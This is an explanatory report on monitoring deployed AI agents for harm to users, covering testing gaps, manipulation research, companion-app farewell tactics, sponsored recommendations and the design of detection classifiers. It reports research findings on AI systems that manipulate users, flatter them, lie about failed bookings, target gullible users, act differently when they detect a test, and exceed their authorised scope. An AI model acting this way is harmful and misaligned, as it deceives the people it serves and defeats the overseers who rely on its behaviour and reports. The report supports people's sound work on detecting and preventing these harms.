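# Monitoring AI Agents After Release to Prevent Harm to Users

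## What monitoring after release is and why testing before release is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is any continuous or repeated measurement of an AI system after a company puts it into use. Companies do it for many reasons, including keeping a service online, catching fraud and protecting users. Users need protection because companies now release AI agents that talk with people for months, remember them and act on their behalf, and some of these agents manipulate, flatter or mislead their users.

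An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, through conversation, tools such as a web browser or an email account, or both. This broad definition covers both a program that books flights and a companion chatbot, which people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a start-up that sells a companion app built on another company's model is only a deployer.

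One harm is manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, whereas persuasion works through evidence and argument. Another is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A third is emotional reliance, an attachment to the system that displaces the user's relationships, duties or wellbeing. A manipulative attempt wrongs the user even if it fails, which is called process harm. If it succeeds, the damage from what the user then believes or does is called outcome harm. Reviewers can find the attempt in transcripts much more easily than the damage, which may occur weeks later and offline.

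OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so a harm that affected one user in 100,000 each week would reach 12,000 people. The products can also act for users. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, its personal agents, called Dots, can notice that a television someone bought has dropped in price and start a refund request once the buyer approves. Meta offers a rival agent, Muse, for free. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company will fund Muse with a cut of transactions. The same article notes that people give such agents access to their messages, email and bank details. A company that earns money when its agent's users buy things has a reason to favor some advice over other advice, and users can't easily check whether it does.

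### What counts as monitoring

In March 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). It defines the post-deployment phase as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. By these definitions, a limited launch to paying customers counts as deployment, and both a yearly study of chat logs and a filter that runs on every message count as monitoring.

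They divide the work into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs transparent and of high quality?
- Security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
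- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Human factors monitoring relates most directly to user harm, since sycophancy and emotional reliance arise from a person's interactions with a system. Functionality monitoring matters when an agent's behaviour drifts after an update, and large-scale impacts monitoring matters when a harm is too diffuse to notice in any single case. The other three kinds of monitoring matter less often, though Rao and colleagues place the detection of deceptive behaviour under security, and a deceptive agent can hurt the person it works for.

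The survey draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and produced a wider range of unsolved problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that the area may be relatively underexplored. That is a tentative inference from a count of remarks and excerpts, and their literature search ended in June 2025. Still, the gaps they list are basic. Companies understand little about who their users are, what they intend, or how their behaviour changes as they keep using a system. One participant said the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or elderly people in care.

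This is harder when the developer and deployer are different organizations. Rao and colleagues, citing an index of company transparency, write that a developer does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use or hears about it from customers, and then passes the information back.

### Why tests before release miss harm

Tests before release do stop some bad models. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Developers also test for effects on users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes user wellbeing in its standard safety evaluations, which gave mixed results compared with the previous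 model. Such tests work when someone has anticipated the failure and it appears during the test. Much harm to users is unanticipated, takes longer to appear, or both.

The same request can produce different behaviour each time, so a test only samples what a system might do. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described running Claude Fable 5.2 many times in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, so a tester who ran the task once would probably have seen honest work. Rare behaviour is far harder to catch. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one such answer (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), while 1.2 billion people with one conversation each would receive roughly 120,000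 of them.

Real users also ask things that testers did not think to ask, and word their requests differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' results before release and their behaviour in the world. In one medical example, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models that scored well on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. In another example, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

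The researchers in the second example found those errors by testing, so part of the lesson is that developers rely on the wrong tests and could choose better ones before launch. But even better tests cover only the situations their designers imagined.

Some harm builds over months and can't be seen in any single exchange. For example, a woman might tell a companion chatbot about a quarrel with her sister every evening for three months, and by the end stop answering her sister's calls. If each reply was kind and took her side, a tester who read any one of them would pass it. To look for this kind of harm before release, a developer would have to run conversations of that length with real people while its competitors released their products. Bengio and colleagues note that little long-term research exists on sustained chatbot use, so it is unclear how common such cases are. This argument for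 monitoring therefore rests more on a plausible mechanism than on data, and much of the missing data would have to come from records of real use.

Products also change after release. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by 2 December the company had extended it to the much cheaper Plus plan, and the agents could now sign in to websites with users' stored passwords. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz that a limited rollout would help the company learn how people actually use the feature, which suggests that testing before release could not fully show this. OpenAI also says the agents learn what matters to each user, so after some weeks each customer's agent has its own store of notes, a combination no tester has tried. Developers also revise the model inside an existing product, as OpenAI did with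 the 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering.

The last difficulty is that some models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

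A model may have this ability without acting on it, and the evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models mention being under test, their behaviour changes little. The newest models may be different. When peralice added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used only one environment, and calls the result very tentative.

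Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the company for barely estimating in which direction the choices moved, or how far. A buyer would want to know this, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results make it look better than it is, and only observation in real use can correct them.

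### From first signal to intervention

Monitoring can go wrong at any of six steps: collecting data, detecting problems, measuring how common they are, reviewing cases, intervening and reporting. In a hypothetical case, a man tells a budgeting agent about his debts, and the agent then urges him to take a loan from one of the deployer's partners, falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight.

Whether anyone can find this out depends first on which records the deployer has kept, such as the messages, the log of pages opened and payments made, the agent's notes about the man, and any complaint he sends. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also lists a model's internal computations and the hardware, along with input prompts and outputs, as places companies can monitor. All of this reduces the user's privacy as soon as the data is collected, before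 anyone has detected anything.

Software usually does the detection because no staff could read so many conversations. A classifier is a program that assigns a message, conversation or action to a category, such as "signs of self-harm" or, in this case, "financial pressure". A model-based monitor is a language model that a company instructs to read transcripts or action logs and flag problems. It is slower and more expensive than a classifier, but it can compare the conversation with the log and detect that the loan offer had no deadline.

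One flagged conversation may be a fluke, so the company has to estimate the problem's prevalence, the share of users or conversations affected, and check whether it rose after the last update. People then review individual cases. Passing a flagged case to a human reviewer, a parent, an emergency contact or the authorities is called escalation. Interventions range from warning the man about the loan to withdrawing the model. Afterwards, someone may file an incident report, a record of actual or narrowly avoided harm, with a company, a database or a regulator. EU law requires providers to do some of this tracking, known as post-market monitoring.

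The later steps get less attention than they deserve. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market in monitoring tools, but one workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a tool had found an anomaly.

### Reading a monitor's error rates

Every automatic monitor misses some real problems and flags some harmless conversations. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a monitor over 1,000 conversations, of which 20 contain a real problem, a prevalence of 2%.

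| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, is 931 out of 980, or 95%. Even with both this high, precision, the share of flags that are real cases, is only 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so a reviewer who opens the flagged conversations will find nothing wrong in nearly three out of four. The company also cannot estimate prevalence from the number of flags alone, because the monitor flagged 6.7% of conversations, more than three times the true share of real cases.

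This happens because harmless conversations so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The rarer the harm, the worse this gets. If the same monitor ran over a million conversations, of which 0.1% were harmful, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 49,950 harmless ones. Fewer than two in every hundred flags would be correct. Either someone would have to read the wrongly flagged conversations too, or the company would have to act on people's private conversations without a human check.

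## How AI agents manipulate users

A monitor can flag manipulation only if someone has defined it, and manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. The budgeting agent, for example, could have shown the man that the partner's loan charged less interest than his credit card, which he could check for himself. Instead it told him, falsely, that the offer ended that night, which discouraged him from checking anything.

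*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), makes the same distinction. It defines manipulation as getting around a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but an agent can also manipulate someone with a true statement. For example, it could accurately remind a lonely woman that nobody has called her all week, just as she is about to log off. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, as the budgeting agent would if it locked the man's account until he signed. Nudging changes how the options are presented, for example by listing the partner's loan first, and leaves the man free to read the rest.

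This definition also requires the manipulator to act deliberately, which is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can reliably establish what it intends. In the experiments, researchers instead looked for manipulative cues in the text, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. A company's monitor can do the same, for example by checking whether a deadline the agent gave was real, without knowing whether the agent meant to mislead.

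Successful manipulation can cause process harm without outcome harm, because it may still leave the person better off. If the partner's loan turned out to be the cheapest available, the agent would have wronged the man even though it saved him money. The difference also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

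### Training on users' approval

An agent can become manipulative without anyone designing it to be. Developers shape a language model partly through reinforcement learning, in which they score its replies and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the score comes from users pressing a thumbs-up button, training strengthens whatever makes them press it. That is usually a useful answer, but with some users it is flattery or a lie they can't detect.

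Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round they collected conversations, gave the best-liked a thumbs up and the worst-liked a thumbs down, retrained the model on those labels and started again. They used four settings:

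- Therapy-style talk: users described an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them, and sometimes advised them on how to do it.
- Booking: the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Advice about a first risky act, such as trying smoking: the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
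- Political questions: the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with a mixed population. Only 2% of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earns the highest score, because encouraging everyone loses approval from the 98% and encouraging nobody loses it from the 2%. The result held even when the details did not explicitly say that a user was gullible.

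Targeting of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a one in eight chance of seeing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also often barely changed after the harmful training, and with 2% susceptible users they no longer differed from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with disappointing results. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. When the trained model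 was allowed to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore find a caring explanation for a dangerous reply.

These were small models from 2024, and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic, and say that repeating the work with real people would be costly and might be unethical. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which used real people and found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. Developers have since shown that training on live traffic is practical. In 2025, the GPT-4o update brought excessive flattery to a mass-market product.

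*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of training on live traffic. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured as breadth (roughly, how many users chat in a given period) and depth (how much they chat). In one-week comparisons on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

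Meta's method partly overlaps with the one Williams and colleagues tested. Its main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The company also built models that predicted whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and used those predictions to choose training examples. Annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about the person rating it. Meta also ran safety classifiers on the chats and blocked unsafe replies. Even so, the measure of success doesn't distinguish a user who stayed because the conversation was fun from one who found it hard to leave.

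Version 12 shows how a training target can drift from its purpose. Meta's automatic scorer rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% when real users tried the version. Meta then treated rates above 65% as a warning. That rule protects engagement from a faulty scorer, but protecting users would need a similar check against some measure of their wellbeing.

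### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, one participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Ending a reply with a question may also be ordinary good conversation, but it looks much more like manipulation when the user has said she wants to go.

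*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tests whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversation logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the rate exceeded 50% among the most engaged users. A farewell shows the app that the user is about to leave, and politeness makes it awkward to leave abruptly then.

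The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and found emotional manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average across the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. The abstract applies it to 1,200 "real farewells", but that total includes Flourish, and the farewells came from a script.

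About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the user's goodbye. Each chat was new and only four exchanges long, so the apps manipulated users by default, even without a long relationship.

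To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. When each person said goodbye, the chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Even with the weakest tactic, a plea not to leave because the chatbot needed them, people stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

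Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that all the tactics produced. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely. One participant had already made clear that they wanted to leave, but went on reassuring the chatbot as it kept pleading.

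A delay of about a minute is a small harm, and the experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether the tactics brought them back the next day. Some of the tactics may drive people away. When another 1,137 people read these replies, the clingy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that watched only cancellations and complaints would therefore probably miss the tactic that kept people longest.

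Some evidence also suggests that companion apps are not generally addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

### Memory and personalization

An agent that remembers its user has a record of which arguments have worked before. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalization, concedes that a model with a record of someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could tailor its appeals to them. It also describes a slower danger, "preference laundering", in which the system gradually shifts what the user wants towards something commercially or politically useful,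 and then appears to be serving the user's own wishes. A record of satisfied requests would not reveal this, because the user would be getting what she asked for.

So far this concern rests mostly on argument, and experiments on personalized persuasion have had conflicting results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In another study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization had only small effects, and the number of facts in a reply mattered more. Both studies concern persuasion in general, and neither shows how an agent could influence a user who had confided in it for a year.

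There is some evidence that AI products respond differently to different users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations to estimate how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond when a user seems vulnerable. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and stayed present, and Character.AI used a mix of strategies. Within each product, responses also seemed to vary with the user's existing psychological risks and attachment to the companion, although this comparison was exploratory. Such differences can be appropriate, since a grieving user needs a different reply from a bored one, but an average over all users can hide how a product responds to those who depend on it most.

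### When an agent recommends or buys

The company behind an AI agent has a commercial conflict of interest when it earns more from one piece of advice than from another. Human salespeople have the same conflict. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials in which AI was as good as people at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. But an AI agent can talk to millions of customers at once, and many of them think of it as their own assistant.

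*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the user's interest and the company's diverge. Most of the models put the company first in a range of such situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94% of cases. Some models also concealed prices. Recommending a more expensive product can be honest if the agent gives the price and says who paid for the recommendation. Hiding either fact is manipulation, because the user can no longer weigh the advice properly.

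Users have a partial defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user (roughly twenty words) removed the bias in every model, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful, a problem that a better comparison does not solve. The defence also depends on the user suspecting a bias, so it would be little help to someone who has told an agent to find a good television and buy it.

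OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company selects them by the topic of the current conversation and does not use past chats or memories. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. An ad beside an answer doesn't mean that the advertiser influenced the answer. But OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user knows that the conversation began with an ad, but may not have that in mind after ten friendly messages.

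### The Google DeepMind experiments

The largest of these experiments on manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, included nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The researchers tested their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. For half of this group, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative cues (explicit steering). For the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again.

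The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant started out opposed to the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the participant started out neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They then asked for a commitment in principle and one involving money:

- In public policy, people could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign.
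- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real $1 bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

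The table gives the study's odds ratios and the share of people who showed each outcome, which is calculated from the study's counts. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome after a chat with the odds after reading the cards. In finance, for example, 316 people strengthened their belief after explicit steering and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. After reading the cards, 99 people strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and if the range in brackets (the 95% confidence interval) includes 1, the result may be due to chance.

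| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
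| **Finance** | | | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| **Health** | | | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
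| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model changed beliefs most in finance, less in public policy and least in health, where non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The model had less influence on whether people committed money. Finance was the only area where clearly more people did so with the model (60% to 62%) than with the cards (52%).

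Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results in health. Participants there rated the model as more repetitive and less helpful, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics. The health cards were also written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the model had a stronger baseline to beat. Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tested a model only on American voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

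A person who changed her mind after a chat may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than manipulated, which is why the researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy". The study also didn't include a chat with a neutral assistant, so the odds ratios combine the effect of the model's goal with the effect of talking instead of reading. In finance, the researchers note, the conversation may simply have helped people understand the funds. Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering isolates manipulation better, because both groups talked to a model with a goal. Explicit steering had a significantly stronger effect on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health.

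### Why counting cues is not enough

To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers also had a language model check every reply in the public policy chats for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two groups of participants behaved almost identically, with no significant differences in beliefs, petitions or donations.

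The individual cues also had mixed associations with belief change. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in chats where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number they tested, and cause could run either way. A model might appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting, for example. By contrast, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that appeals to authority and emotional framing had the strongest effects on behaviour, and that some effects lasted at least a week. A cue's effect may therefore depend on the setting.

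Manipulative cues are the easiest part of manipulation to find in a transcript, but a company that monitors them can't tell from the cues alone whether its agent is changing people's decisions. If cues have fallen by two-thirds since the last update, the agent is doing less process harm, which is a real improvement, but the company can't conclude that it is changing fewer people's decisions. If reviewers start with the conversations that contain the most cues, they may spend their time on users who were annoyed but not persuaded, before they get to a user who took out a loan without complaint. To find outcome harm, the company has to look at what people did next, such as what they bought, cancelled or regretted.

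Even the count of cues is uncertain. The automatic judge matched expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a deliberately difficult set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below 0. When raters can't agree on whether a sentence is an appeal to fear or a fair warning, a percentage of manipulative replies is less reliable than its precision suggests.

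### What the experiments say about ordinary use

These experiments show what a model can do under certain conditions, but not how common manipulation is or what share of real users come to harm. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal, and participants risked a few dollars at most. Williams and colleagues invented both the users and their weaknesses.

This is correct about frequency, but it is a weaker reason to think that ordinary products are safe. The researchers did not instruct the companion apps in the audit to manipulate anyone, and although the user was artificial, the replies came from products on sale. Hidden goals are also not unusual outside a laboratory. A deployer that tells its agent to promote a partner's loans creates something close to the non-explicit steering condition, in which 8.8% of replies contained a cue even though the instructions forbade deception.

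The experiments may exaggerate the danger because the stakes were low, and people may think harder about their savings than about a $1 bonus. But they may also understate it, because ethics rules limited what the researchers could let the model say, the chats were short, and no participant had spent months confiding in the agent. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, where an agent could plausibly have more influence.

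A separate set of simulated policy conversations gives one hint about models without a hidden goal. When the researchers told the model simply to help the user reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. Both steered figures are more than double those from the chats with real people, so simulated users are a poor guide to the true rate. The 1.9% figure is also low enough that the judge's mistakes could account for much of it.

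## Detecting harmful conversations automatically

Developers have published more about detecting self-harm, delusion and emotional reliance than about detecting manipulation, partly because people in crisis often say so, while people being manipulated usually don't know it. Detection software works in much the same way for all of these harms. It scores text, combines the scores from many messages and compares the result with a threshold.

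### From text to a score

A monitor usually receives some of the preceding conversation along with the message it is checking, because the message's meaning can depend on what came before. Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "After Friday nobody will have to worry about me." This is good news if he has been describing the end of a long medical treatment, but it may be a warning of suicide if he has been saying that he is a burden on his family.

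Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor of this kind in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it is sentient, and gave examples that did and didn't fit each definition. For each definition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash read a message and the three before it, then scored how well the message fit from 0 (no match) to 10 (a perfect match).

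OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a simpler set of tools a year earlier in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). It has 25 classifiers, each of which is a written question for a language model. One question is whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey", and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers first check the whole conversation for themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other twenty look for specific signs, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has returned a yes. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but if the broad classifiers miss a relevant conversation, the specific ones never run on it.

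Anthropic runs several versions of its own model, Claude, as classifiers at once, each looking for a particular type of harm. Some are prompted, meaning a general model follows a written definition, and the company can change what they look for by editing that definition. Others are fine-tuned, meaning the model has had extra training for the task. A smaller and cheaper fine-tuned model can often do the job, but the company has to train it again if the definition changes.

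Account data can matter as well as text. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes stronger blocks on self-harm content for minors and for people who haven't logged in, so ChatGPT may show a reply to an adult that it would withhold from a child. Some useful information never reaches the monitor. Phang and colleagues studied voice conversations through text transcripts, which leave out tone of voice, so a woman who said she was fine while crying would have seemed fine. They also analysed only English conversations.

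### One message or a whole conversation

Scoring messages one at a time is quick and shows a reviewer exactly where the problem is, but it can miss gradual changes over a conversation. In an interview in Psychiatric Times (2026), two researchers explain that a chatbot might respond well to the first mention of suicidal thoughts and then become more accommodating as the user pushes back. Each reply may differ only slightly from the one before.

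The simplest way to combine message scores is to flag a conversation if any of its messages is flagged. Phang and colleagues used this rule for part of their work, and they note that it produces more false positives in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent. A harmless conversation of 14 messages, the median length in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, has a 13% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁴). With 100 messages, the chance is 63%.

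A company could instead look at the share of messages that are flagged, or at whether that share is rising. These measures suit sycophancy and emotional reliance, where one sentence means little. The any-message rule is better for emergencies, because one clear statement of intent to die is enough to justify a response but would hardly change the share or trend if it came among 500 messages about cooking.

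A model can also monitor the entire conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a monitor for parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond like the one a fan may feel with a celebrity. After every turn, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the conversation so far and judges whether it has become parasocial. It repeats each judgment several times because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

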